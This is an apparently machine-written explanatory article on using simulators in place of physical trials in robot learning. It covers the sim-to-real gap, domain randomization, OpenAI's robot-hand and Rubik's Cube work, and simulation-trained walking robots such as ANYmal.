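# Simulation as a substitute for slow physical testing, and the sim-to-real gap

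## How simulators speed up feedback and why their results may not transfer

A simulator is a program that predicts what a physical system will do next. Some simulators use equations, such as the laws of motion for a robot arm, some use patterns learned from recorded data, and some use both. Engineers and scientists use simulators to replace some physical tests of robots, fusion plasmas, materials and drugs. But every simulator leaves something out, so a result found in one may not hold in the real world. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behavior the sim-to-real gap, or the reality gap.

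People accept that risk because physical trials are slow and expensive. A robot learning to stack cups has to make each attempt in real time, while someone watches that it breaks nothing and then puts the cups back. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, note that the RT-1 project needed 13 robots and 17 months to record roughly 130,000 demonstrations, or about twenty per robot per day. Automation helps, but the trials are still slow. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots and laboratories, mention an automated setup that ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours, or roughly one every hundred seconds, with three human interventions.

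Biological experiments are even slower. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, notes that growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years.

### Slow feedback as a speed limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from such delays that AI methods can improve quickly, while useful applications can develop only as fast as the outside world allows. The program AlphaZero and self-driving cars both improved by acting, collecting the results and using them to act better. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger developers could make each round of driving than the one before.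 Some knowledge also requires experiments on people or organisations, which Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let anyone scale up rapidly. In a later guide to the paper, they add that an AI system cannot remove limits of this kind by improving its own design.

The argument is explicitly limited to consequential applications that developers cannot easily simulate and in which errors can do serious harm. Chess falls outside it because a program that applies the rules of chess simulates the game perfectly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan accepts that "truly convincing simulations" would count against the thesis.

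Amodei, often read as the optimist here, starts from much the same premise. He lists the speed of the outside world first among the things that hold intelligence back, and he thinks a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten. He expects that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" such obstacles, mostly through better experiments, such as learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, inventing new instruments, and running more work in parallel. He mentions simulation only in passing, as one possible way to predict effects in humans and so cut the number of rounds in clinical trials. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in one, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Both sides therefore leave room for simulation,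 but neither shows how much of the waiting it can remove. That depends on how good the simulators are and differs a great deal from field to field.

### What a simulator offers

A robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it senses into what it does. In reinforcement learning, a computer trains the policy by trial and error, using a numerical score. One attempt from a starting state to the end is called a rollout, whether it happens in a simulator or on a real machine. A rollout's score is the sum of small rewards along the way, such as one point for every second that a walking robot stays upright, usually with somewhat less weight on later rewards. The average score over many rollouts is the policy's expected return, written J(π) for a policy π. Training raises J(π) by making small adjustments to the policy, and it needs an enormous number of rollouts, most of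 which end badly at first.

Simulators generate rollouts quickly because they can run faster than real time and because one computer can simulate thousands of robots at once. Isaac Gym, a simulator from around 2021 that ran both the physics and the learning on a single graphics processor, was a hundred to a thousand times faster than pipelines on ordinary processors, according to He and Xu. Small problems now take very little computing time. The roboticist Guanya Shi's lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning* includes a policy that took 18 seconds to train on a 2020 laptop.

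A simulated robot can also fall ten thousand times without wearing out a gear or hurting a bystander. After each fall, the simulator can put every object back exactly where it was, or it can save a state halfway through a task and return to it later. It also provides quantities that the robot's own sensors do not measure, such as the exact friction of the floor. Engineers use these quantities during training, but the finished policy has to work without them.

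Besides being faster than physical tests, simulators can be reset, which is valuable in itself. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, on simulated robots. The benchmark has 1,156 tasks on 47 robots, including untying a knot and turning the page of a book. Its standard condition imitates a real robot by giving the agent camera images and other sensor readings and, by default, not letting it start again. On 391 of the harder tasks, the researchers gave the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, back some of what a simulator can provide.

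| What the agent could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only, no resets by default | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets with saved states | 53% |
| Sensors, exact states and resets | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

The jump from 28% to 53% came from resets, which gave the agent another try at the hard part of a task. Of the successes with resets, 66% came in an episode that began from a saved state, so the agent had kept a good position and repeated only the step that was giving it trouble. Faster computation does not explain the jump, because in 341 of the 391 tasks the simulated world stood still while the model worked out its next move.

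The difference was largest where a task needed precision. Wang and colleagues looked at 91 failures at steps that require a tight fit, an exact pose or path, or contact with a moving object. A plain second run, which differed only in hiding the signal that announces success, solved 19% of them. Runs with exact object states solved 21%, and runs with resets solved 36%. Exact states helped more at coarser steps, such as putting something in a container, where they solved 34% of 97 failures, compared with 14% for the plain second run. Knowing exactly where a part is seems to help little with fitting it into a narrow slot if the agent gets only one attempt.

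These numbers come from one attempt per test, so a solved task means only that one episode ended well, not that the policy works every time. They also come entirely from simulation. Real hardware has no saved states, as Li and colleagues observe, so a laboratory that wants comparable trials must build a reset mechanism or pay someone to reset the equipment. An agent therefore loses the benefit of saved states when it leaves the simulator, even if the simulator's physics are perfect.

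### The sim-to-real gap and the performance gap

No simulator reproduces physics perfectly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the reality gap as the mismatch between the simulator and the real world. For a given action and a given state of the robot and its surroundings, the simulator predicts one distribution of possible next states, and the real world produces another. The dynamics part of the gap is the distance between these distributions, averaged over the states and actions that occur in the real system. A second part makes the same comparison for sensors, such as between what a simulated camera and a real one would show in the same state.

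The performance gap concerns a single policy and compares its two scores:

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Li and colleagues describe ReSkill, a system that rebuilt eight real tasks in simulation, developed a control program for each, and ran the programs unchanged on a real robot. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials (90%) and 62 of 80 real ones (77.5%). Li and colleagues say that researchers rarely measure whether success in simulation carries over to the real robot.

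A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. For example, a walking policy that uses no camera is unaffected if the simulator renders grass in the wrong shade of green. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact copy of the world is unachievable, and unnecessary if the policy tolerates the differences. They define the goal of transfer as minimizing the performance gap, which is too loose if taken literally, because a policy that falls over immediately in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. The engineer wants a high J_real, and a small gap is useful because it makes J_sim a believable estimate of J_real.

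The survey sorts the sources of the reality gap into four groups:

- Dynamics, meaning how things move and touch. Many simulators reduce contact to a few points with a simple friction rule, so an object that stayed in the gripper in simulation may slip out of the real one.
- Perception. A real depth camera loses data in patterns around the edges of objects, where a simulated one often adds only uniform random noise.
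- Actuation. Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded force at once. Real motors lag, and they may ignore very small commands altogether.
- System design, which covers the rest of the machine. Messages between the computer and a real robot can arrive late or get lost, whereas simulated ones arrive almost perfectly.

Shi classifies simulator errors differently, in a way that affects the choice of remedy. Sometimes the simulator has the right equation but a wrong number in it, such as a robot's mass or the friction of a floor. Other times it omits an effect entirely, as many simulators do with the complicated airflow around a drone or tyre behaviour off road.

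Engineers have three main remedies for the sim-to-real gap. System identification means measuring the real system to set the simulator's parameters. A residual model is a correction learned from real recordings and added to the simulator's predictions. Domain randomization means training a policy across many simulators with varied physics or appearance, so that it tolerates the differences.

System identification can correct wrong parameter values but does little about physical effects the simulator leaves out. If the simulator treats a soft object as rigid, no choice of mass or friction will make it bend. A residual model can add the missing behaviour, but only where someone has recorded enough of it. Randomization spares engineers much of the measuring, but it changes the policy and leaves each simulator as inaccurate as before. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend combining such methods,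 testing the policy on the real robot, adjusting the simulator to match what happened, and training again, so physical trials remain part of the process even when all the learning takes place in simulation.

### How training exploits simulator errors

A simulator's errors usually do more harm to a policy trained in it than to one picked at random, because training tries variations of the policy and keeps those that score higher. A variation can score higher because it does the task better or because the simulator's errors raise its score, and the score alone does not show which. For example, simplified contact models can produce forces that do not exist in nature. If such a force pushes a simulated robot forward, training will strengthen whatever movement triggers it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score very well "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific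 corner cases".

A little algebra makes the effect exact. Write the simulated score of a policy as its real score plus an error:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

Let A be the policy with the highest simulated score and B the policy with the highest real score. Since A wins in simulation, J_real(A) + e(A) is at least as large as J_real(B) + e(B). Rearranging gives

e(A) − e(B) ≥ J_real(B) − J_real(A) ≥ 0

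where the last step holds because B is the best policy in reality. So the simulator always overrates its own winner at least as much as it overrates the truly best policy. The performance lost by deploying A is at most the difference between the two errors.

An error that adds the same amount to every policy's score therefore doesn't change which policy is chosen, however large a performance gap it creates. An error that affects only one rare situation can do serious damage if a policy can reach that situation and score higher because of the error. A small average reality gap can be falsely reassuring because it is averaged over situations that occur in the real system, while training pushes the policy towards situations where the simulator overestimates its performance. A faster simulator allows more rollouts, which tends to uncover more of these situations. Small errors can also accumulate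 over a long rollout.

The same mechanism appears when the flaw is in the scoring rather than the physics. Li and colleagues report an experiment called CriticHack, in which researchers trained a robot policy against a neural network that estimated whether the task had succeeded. Real task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot handled the wrong object also rose, by 10.9 points. One scoring network in the experiment did worse than chance at telling these failures from successes. When the researchers instead trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, which was not a significant change.

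A car on a bend shows the problem with a single wrong number. To follow a bend of radius r at speed v, a car of mass m needs a sideways force of mv²/r. The tyres can supply at most μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, 9.81 m/s². Setting the two equal, the mass cancels and the highest possible speed is

v = √(μgr)

Suppose a model car takes a bend with a radius of 2 m. The simulator assumes a friction coefficient of μ = 1.0, which allows a maximum speed of 4.43 m/s, but the real surface has μ = 0.8, which allows only 3.96 m/s. If the score rewards a fast lap, training pushes the speed up to 4.43 m/s, because every slower policy loses time. On the real track, the car slides off because the tyres would need a bend radius of at least 2.5 m to hold that speed.

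The simulator correctly predicts whether the car stays on the road except at speeds between 3.96 and 4.43 m/s, and training ends at the top of that range. An engineer who checked the simulator by driving the real car at 3 m/s would have found no error.

In this example, overestimating friction ruins the whole run, while underestimating it loses some time. If the simulator had assumed μ = 0.6, the policy would have cornered at 3.43 m/s, about 13% below the real limit, and got round safely.

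An obvious response is to leave a margin. A policy that stays 15% below the simulated limit corners at 3.77 m/s, which keeps the car on the road but is about 5% slower than necessary. But the simulator provides no way to tell whether 15% is the right margin. It is enough only if the friction coefficient is at least about 0.72. At μ = 0.7 the limit is 3.71 m/s and the car slides again, while at μ = 1.0 the car corners 15% slower than it could. He and Xu similarly conclude that training for the worst case helps when the target is unknown and failure is expensive, but "wastes performance otherwise".

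With less effort, the engineer could measure a few real skids, find that μ is 0.8, and correct the simulator. Without those measurements, the engineer could randomise the friction between, say, 0.7 and 1.1 and penalise slides heavily. A policy that can't sense grip would then settle near 3.71 m/s, the safe speed for the slipperiest surface in the range. If the grip changes as the tyres heat up, no single value of μ is right, and the engineer needs recordings of real laps to fit a residual model.

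## A robot hand trained on randomized physics

In 2018 the AI company OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block over in the fingers of a robot hand, with no practice on the hand itself. The hand was a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered model whose motors move the joints by pulling on tendons. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the hand kept breaking even during the final tests, and that each repair tended to change how it behaved.

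The team's simulator modeled the hand only roughly. It applied force directly at the joints, without tendons, and treated all contacts as contacts between rigid bodies. The team calibrated the simulator with measurements of the real hand and used domain randomization to cover the remaining errors. Domain randomization was fairly new. He and Xu recount that researchers used it in 2017 to train an object detector purely on synthetic images, and in 2018 to train a real robot to push objects.

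Each trial began with the block on the palm and a target orientation for the hand to turn it to. When the block came within 0.4 radians of the target, about 23 degrees, the computer set a new one. The trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets.

### What OpenAI varied

Before each simulated attempt, a program multiplied the simulator's physical values by random factors.

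| Simulated quantity | Range of the random factor |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Masses of the block and the parts of the hand | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Damping in the joints | 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 |

The program also tilted gravity slightly and shifted the joint limits. It imitated effects that the simulator lacked, such as delays, slack in the motors and tracking markers that briefly froze. It applied small random pushes to the block to help account for effects nobody had anticipated. For a version that located the block with three cameras, the program also varied colours, lighting and camera positions.

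The team did not use the touch sensors in the hand's fingertips. The sensors' readings depended on air pressure and temperature as well as force, so nobody could simulate them convincingly. The policy instead used the positions of the fingertips and the block.

Randomization made training take much longer. Without it, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience, which took an hour and a half on 6,144 processor cores. With it, reaching the same performance took about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours of computing.

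The extra training improved performance on the real hand. Over ten trials, the policy with full randomization reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with 0 for a policy trained with no randomization. Leaving out only the varied physics gave a median of 2, and so did leaving out only the stand-ins for missing effects. The camera version reached a median of 11.5.

Even the fully randomized policy performed much worse on the real hand than in simulation. Its median in simulation was 50 targets, the most a trial allowed, while its ten real trials ranged from 50 down to 1. Some failures came from details that the randomization didn't cover. For example, an edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole, and the simulated hand had no screw holes. The team also tried a sphere but got only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they had not randomized any of the settings for rolling.

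### Automatic domain randomization

OpenAI's engineers had chosen the 2018 ranges by hand, over months of adjusting the simulator and checking the result on the robot. This tied the policy to that robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reran the policy after upgrading the hand, and its median fell from 13 targets to 2.

Their replacement, automatic domain randomization, sets the ranges during training:

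1. Every parameter starts at a single calibrated value, so at first there is only one simulator.
2. The program picks a parameter at random, such as friction, and sets it to the lower or upper edge of its current range. It draws the other parameters at random from their own ranges.
3. The policy makes an attempt in this simulator, and the program records the number of successes under that edge.
4. Once an edge has enough results, the program averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the edge outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the edge inwards. Otherwise the edge stays put.
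5. The program clears those results and repeats the test with another parameter. Meanwhile, the policy keeps training on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

Testing at the edge matters because a policy could do well on average across a range and still fail at its extremes. Each edge moves separately, so training can extend to much heavier cubes without extending to much lighter ones.

In simulated tests, a policy whose ranges started narrow and widened as it improved learned faster than policies that faced wide, fixed ranges from the beginning. Among the fixed-range policies, those with wider ranges learned more slowly.

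Akkaya and colleagues measured the breadth of the randomization by averaging the logarithm of the range's width over all d parameters:

breadth = (1/d) × Σ log(upper edge − lower edge)

They then trained one policy with the manual ranges and one with automatic ranges, each for just under 14 days on the same amount of hardware. The manual policy did slightly better in simulation, averaging 42.5 targets against 40.5, but that test used the same manual ranges it had trained on. On the real hand, the manual policy averaged 2.7 targets and the automatic one averaged 13.3. By the breadth measure, the automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide, on average, as any the manual policy could handle.

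A policy trained for longer on more computing hardware averaged 32 targets on the real hand, with a median of 42. Real trials were still so demanding that the team tested only seven policies on this task, ten times each.

### Solving the Rubik's Cube

A standard program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube. Each move either rotated the top face a quarter turn or flipped the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

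The simulated cube had 26 separate pieces. With perfectly square pieces it jammed too easily, so the engineers bevelled the edges. They calibrated the cube only roughly, since they just needed a plausible starting point for randomization. They calibrated the hand more carefully. They sent identical commands to the real and simulated hands, compared the joint movements, and added simulated tendons and pulleys until the movements matched more closely, which improved performance significantly.

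Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 cores each, and used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. That total includes training during development, when the simulator and network were still changing, as well as one final run.

In each real-world trial, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it. Akkaya and colleagues treat this as equivalent to solving a scrambled cube, because the same moves in reverse would solve it. Every trial used the same sequence of 43 steps, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips. Most trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces, while cameras tracked its position.

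| Policy and sensing | Completed half (22 steps) | Completed all 43 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks of training, sensor cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks, sensor cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, several months, sensor cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same months-long policy, cameras only | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The 20% success rate is for the hardest possible case, since almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 quarter turns. The success rate was 60% for the easier half sequence of 15 face turns. Ten trials are too few to estimate either rate precisely. For 2 successes in 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%.

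A fairly reliable hand can also have a low success rate on a long sequence. If each step had the same chance of success, a hand that finished all 43 steps 20% of the time would succeed at each step about 96% of the time.

Randomization had its clearest effect on the camera system. Without it, the network that estimated the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. Training on randomized images raised the simulated error to 6.5 degrees but cut the real error to 7.8, and only this network worked on the real hand.

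### How memory lets a policy infer the physics

By the end of training, the simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², a far wider range than occurs on Earth, where gravity is about 9.8 m/s². Akkaya and colleagues hypothesized that such a wide range prevents the network from memorizing a separate solution for each simulator, so it has to learn to identify the physics of the one it is in.

This requires memory, because the network can't tell from a single snapshot of the fingers and the cube how heavy the cube is or how quickly a finger responds. It has to observe the movement that follows a push. Most of the randomized values stay the same throughout an attempt, so information from the first few seconds remains useful until the end. OpenAI therefore used an LSTM, a neural network that carries an internal state from one moment to the next. Training favors keeping information in that state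 that helps the network choose better movements later, since those movements raise the score.

The car rounding a bend in the previous section would benefit in the same way. A policy that stores how much the car slid on the last bend can go faster when the road has good grip, instead of always driving slowly enough for the slipperiest surface.

In the 2018 tests on the real hand, the policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets, while two versions without memory in the policy reached medians of 3.5 and 3. Memory made no difference in simulation without randomization, as one would expect if it mainly helps the policy identify physics that vary.

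The researchers also looked for this information in the network's internal state. After the network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, they could predict from that state whether the block was larger or smaller than average with 80% accuracy. For the Rubik's Cube policy, similar predictions were over 80% accurate for the cube's size but only 50% to 60% accurate for its mass, and guessing would give 50%. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that mass matters less to this policy because it turns the cube slowly and deliberately, whereas the block policy tosses the block around.

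They then ran 10,000 simulated trials of repeated cube flips. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through, the next flip took longer, and then the times recovered. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined, though the policy never fully made up for the lost joint.

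This is good evidence of adaptation in simulation. The evidence from the real hand is weaker. It consists of the 2018 memory comparison and an unquantified impression that the Rubik's Cube policy was more likely to drop the cube early on. In adapting this way, the policy in effect measures the physical system while using it. Akkaya and colleagues note that other fields call this online system identification.

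### When measuring works better

Engineers can also do the measuring beforehand, which may take far fewer resources in simple systems. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches on a motor-driven pendulum. To run enough repetitions, they replaced the real pendulum with a second simulator and hid its mass and length from the training program. The hidden mass was 2.0 and the hidden length was 1.5, and the starting guess for both was 1.0.

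They varied how many rollouts of the hidden pendulum the program could use to estimate the two values, from none to 50. They also varied how widely training randomized the values around the estimate, from not at all to 50% either way. They tested five settings for each and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 250 training runs. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better.

With no measurements and no randomization, the average return was −771. Five measured rollouts raised it to about −420 and ten raised it to −344, but more rollouts barely improved it. Once the program had any measurements, randomization lowered the return, by between 165 and 198 points at the widest setting.

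Rizvi and Tomar also tried randomizing both values over the entire plausible range, 0.3 to 3.0, without taking any measurements. The range included the true pendulum's values, yet the return was −749, statistically indistinguishable from doing nothing. Their explanation is that a single policy for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one.

The paper gives an important limit on this result. Both simulators used the same equations, so the right mass and length would make the training simulator match "reality" exactly. A real robot also has friction, slack, delays and contacts that no choice of mass and length will reproduce, and according to the paper, randomization should be more useful in that case.

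Two other features of the experiment probably made randomization perform worse. Rizvi and Tomar don't mention giving their policies memory, and OpenAI's policies without memory also coped badly with varied physics. Rizvi and Tomar also trained every policy for the same 75,000 steps, though they acknowledge that a wide randomization range may need more. OpenAI's block policy needed about 33 times as much experience with randomization as without it. The pendulum results therefore strongly support measuring a few simple quantities first, but are only weak evidence against randomization in general.

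### When randomization is necessary

Adjusting a few numbers in a simulator can't make its soil match real soil, for example. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to dig obstacles out of the ground with a 12-ton excavator. Their simulator represents the soil around the obstacle as cubes about 20 cm across.

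Before each dig, the policy receives a map of the ground's height and the outline of the obstacle. It chooses where to put the bucket, how deep to go and how far to drag it. The main randomization varied the soil's friction and mass, the amount of soil on top of the obstacle, the camera's position and the obstacle's shape, among other things. The researchers compared this policy with one trained by varying only parameters they considered irrelevant to the task.

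On the real excavator, the policy trained with the main randomization succeeded over 90% of the time, and the policy trained without it under 20%. Both results held in a second simulator with more accurate soil, where the obstacles were logs and rocks. The successful policy dug around an obstacle step by step, while the other kept digging in similar places until it failed.

But the randomization here both covered errors in the soil physics and gave the policy a greater variety of obstacles to practise on. Without randomization, the simulated obstacle is a single box with no soil on top, whereas the real ones were I-shaped and L-shaped pieces of steel. The added variety probably accounts for some of the difference between 20% and 90%. Measuring one site more carefully wouldn't have helped with obstacle variety, because the next obstacle would have a different shape. Kadokawa and colleagues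 didn't test a policy trained on measured soil, so their experiment shows that randomization was needed but not how it compares with system identification.

Real data was still needed, because the system that finds obstacles in camera images was trained on real photographs labelled by hand. The policy was also slower than a professional operator, taking about 230 seconds per obstacle compared with 100.

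Rizvi and Tomar advise measuring what can be measured and randomizing the uncertainty that remains, which fits these cases well. OpenAI did both, and He and Xu describe a four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomization failed until its designers improved the simulated motors. I would add one qualification, based on the excavator. Where conditions change from one job to the next, measuring today's conditions accurately does not replace varied training.

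### Robot hands in 2026

Researchers still use much of OpenAI's method. Abuelsamen's *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands, 54 of which train policies by reinforcement learning in simulation. About half of those 54 first train a "teacher" policy that has access to exact simulated quantities, such as the object's speed and friction, then train a "student" to copy it using only what the real robot's cameras and joint sensors provide. Researchers also still use automatic domain randomization. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) applies it to a cube-turning task with 2 billion simulated frames, but reports only simulated results for that task.

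Results on real hands remain uneven. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) describes a test of cube reorientation on the LEAP Hand. The researchers had measured their hardware and randomized the simulator, but they still report a significant performance gap. Their best policy averaged 2.0 successes before dropping the cube, with a range of 0 to 6 over ten trials.

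That looks far worse than OpenAI's average of 18.8 in 2018, but the hands and test conditions differ. Abuelsamen warns that success rates from two papers usually don't measure the same event, and only 70 of the 113 papers give the number of trials behind a rate. The standard can also change within one project. *PTLD* (2026), which trained a hand to reorient objects by touch, counted a simulated attempt as successful within 20 degrees of the target but allowed about 30 degrees on the real hand, which makes the gap between simulated and real performance look smaller than it is.

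Some groups make the task easier or add real practice. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), the policy transfers zero-shot, with no further training on the real hand, but turns a cube around only one fixed axis. The *SERNF* (2026) researchers, citing the large sim-to-real gap, gave a policy from randomized simulation seven 15-minute rounds of practice on the real hand. In *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, Hong and Zhang (2026) kept all the robot's training in simulation, but first matched the simulated motors to the real ones and then randomized friction, object size and weight.

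A growing share of the field trains hands on human demonstrations instead. According to Abuelsamen, 22 of the survey's 34 papers from 2025 and 8 of its 13 from 2026 use these methods. This approach produced one of the best recent results with a Rubik's Cube. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 435 successful turns, about half an hour of recorded movement, that people had performed by controlling the robot hand remotely. The policy succeeded in 99% of 300 real turns, and the complete system solved all ten scrambled cubes it attempted, in an average of 137 seconds.

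Their puzzle was much easier than OpenAI's. It was a 2×2×2 cube with tracking markers, and the thumb and middle finger held it still while the other fingers turned two of its layers. The robot could also put the cube down on a table, pick it up in a new position and plan again. This matters in a long solution because a hand that couldn't recover from a failure would complete a 43-step sequence only about 65% of the time, even if each step had a 99% chance of success.

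## Walking robots and racing drones

Simulation has replaced far more physical practice for walking robots and racing drones than for robot hands. Engineers now train walking and flying policies almost entirely in a simulator, sometimes in minutes. They use the real machine mostly to measure the simulator's errors and to test the finished policy.

A robot can also learn to walk without a simulator. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged robot, Minitaur, directly on the hardware, with a method that needs only a modest number of trials. But they warn that long trial and error can damage a legged robot. Tuning a learning method also takes repeated runs, which may be impractical on a physical machine.

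### Learning how real motors behave

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, with a weight of 32 kg and 12 motorized joints. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained it entirely in simulation to walk, run and get up after a fall.

The robot's body was fairly easy to simulate because its legs are rigid pieces joined by good ball bearings, which standard equations of motion describe well. The motors were much harder to simulate. The policy sends each joint a target angle, which software converts into a desired torque (turning force), then a current, then a voltage. The motor turns a gearbox, the gearbox stretches a spring, and the spring moves the joint. The joint responds after a delay that depends on the size of the movement. An earlier attempt to describe these motors with equations needed nearly a hundred parameters.

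Minitaur doesn't have this problem, because its motors drive the legs directly. It is the robot from 2018 mentioned in the previous section, whose designers made randomization work by improving the simulated motors. They could do so with equations. For ANYmal, Hwangbo and colleagues used a neural network instead:

1. They made the robot's feet trace waves of different heights and speeds, repeatedly touching the ground, while people pushed the robot around by hand.
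2. They recorded each joint 400 times a second, noting its speed, its torque and the difference between its commanded and actual angles. With 12 joints recording at once, less than four minutes produced over a million samples.
3. They trained a small network to predict the torque from the angle errors and speeds at that moment, 0.01 seconds earlier and 0.02 seconds earlier. The short history helps because the motor has internal states that no sensor measures.
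4. In the simulator, the network calculated the torque at each joint, and the equations of motion calculated how the body moved as a result.

This is called an actuator network. It replaces the whole motor model, whereas a residual model corrects an existing one. When the real robot walked using the finished policies, the network's torque predictions were off by about 0.97 newton-meters, compared with 5.74 for a model of an ideal motor, which delivers any torque instantly. The network's error was 0.74 on held-out data from the original recordings, so it lost some accuracy on the movements the policies produced.

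The team also randomized the robot's body, using 30 versions whose parts varied in mass by up to 15% either way. But this could not make up for a bad motor model. Hwangbo and colleagues trained one policy with ideal motors and another with motor equations they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, neither policy took a single step without falling. The legs shook violently, probably because the modeled delays were wrong.

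The policy trained with the actuator network reached 1.5 m/s on the real ANYmal robot, compared with 1.58 m/s in simulation. The robot's previous record was 1.2 m/s. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine starting positions the team tried, including one that was almost upside down. This policy worked on the first attempt on the real robot, though the team later loosened a limit on joint speed to make it fully reliable.

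### Teacher-student training

Robots running those policies walked on flat laboratory floors. Natural ground is harder because a robot can't directly measure how slippery or soft it is, and cameras and laser scanners can register snow or tall grass as solid ground. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues therefore trained ANYmal to walk blind, using only its joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which measures how the body turns and accelerates.

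Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't produce a walking policy from these sensors in a reasonable time, so the team split the problem in two. First they trained a teacher policy with access to the simulator's hidden state, including the shape of the ground around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any pushes on the body. One part of the teacher's network compressed this information into a short list of numbers, l*, and the rest used those numbers to choose an action, a*.

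They then trained a student policy that received only a recent history of sensor readings. The student produced its own list, l, and its own action, a, and training reduced the difference from the teacher's:

loss = (a* − a)² + (l* − l)²

The first term trains the student to copy the teacher's actions, and the second trains it to infer from its sensor history the information about the ground that the teacher was given.

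During this stage the student controlled the simulated robot, and the teacher calculated the action it would have taken at each moment. This gave the student examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Recordings of the teacher walking would not have included such examples, because a competent teacher would never make those mistakes.

The simulator also adjusted the terrain as the policies improved, favoring ground that the current policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time. All the simulated terrain was rigid, but the finished policy walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water without further training. On moss it averaged 0.45 m/s, compared with 0.20 m/s for the best earlier controller, and it crossed vegetation where that controller failed. Two robots also used the policy without any failures in four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics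 competition run by DARPA, a US defense research agency.

One likely reason rigid ground was enough is that the policy didn't need to recognize mud, only to respond when a foot stopped too early, sank too far or slid. Rigid steps, slopes and slippery floors cause similar disturbances. For example, when a front foot hit a step, the policy lifted it as high as 22.5 cm on the next swing, compared with about 13 cm on flat ground, though nobody had programmed that reflex. The policy also coped with a 10 kg load, almost a quarter of the robot's weight, that the team had never simulated.

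Teacher-student training has since become common, including for the robot hands in the previous section. He and Xu also describe a related method, rapid motor adaptation, in which a separate network estimates the hidden conditions so that a smaller four-legged robot can adjust within a fraction of a second.

### Thousands of robots on one graphics processor

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues took under four minutes to train ANYmal to walk on flat ground, and under 20 to train it to cross stairs, slopes and obstacles. They ran the Isaac Gym simulator on a single graphics processor.

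For the longer run, they simulated 4,096 robots at once. Each robot took 24 steps between updates to the policy, a step being one decision by the policy and lasting 0.02 seconds of simulated time. Training took 1,500 updates:

4,096 × 24 × 1,500 ≈ 147 million steps

147 million × 0.02 s ≈ 2.95 million s ≈ 34 days

One real robot would need 34 days of nonstop walking to collect that much experience. Dividing 34 days by 20 minutes gives a speed-up of about 2,500 times.

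| Training run | Simulated experience | Computing time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal walking, 2019, one desktop computer | 9 days | 4 hours | about 54 times |
| ANYmal getting up, 2019, one desktop computer | 79 days | 11 hours | about 170 times |
| ANYmal on rough ground, 2021, one graphics processor | 34 days | under 20 minutes | about 2,500 times |
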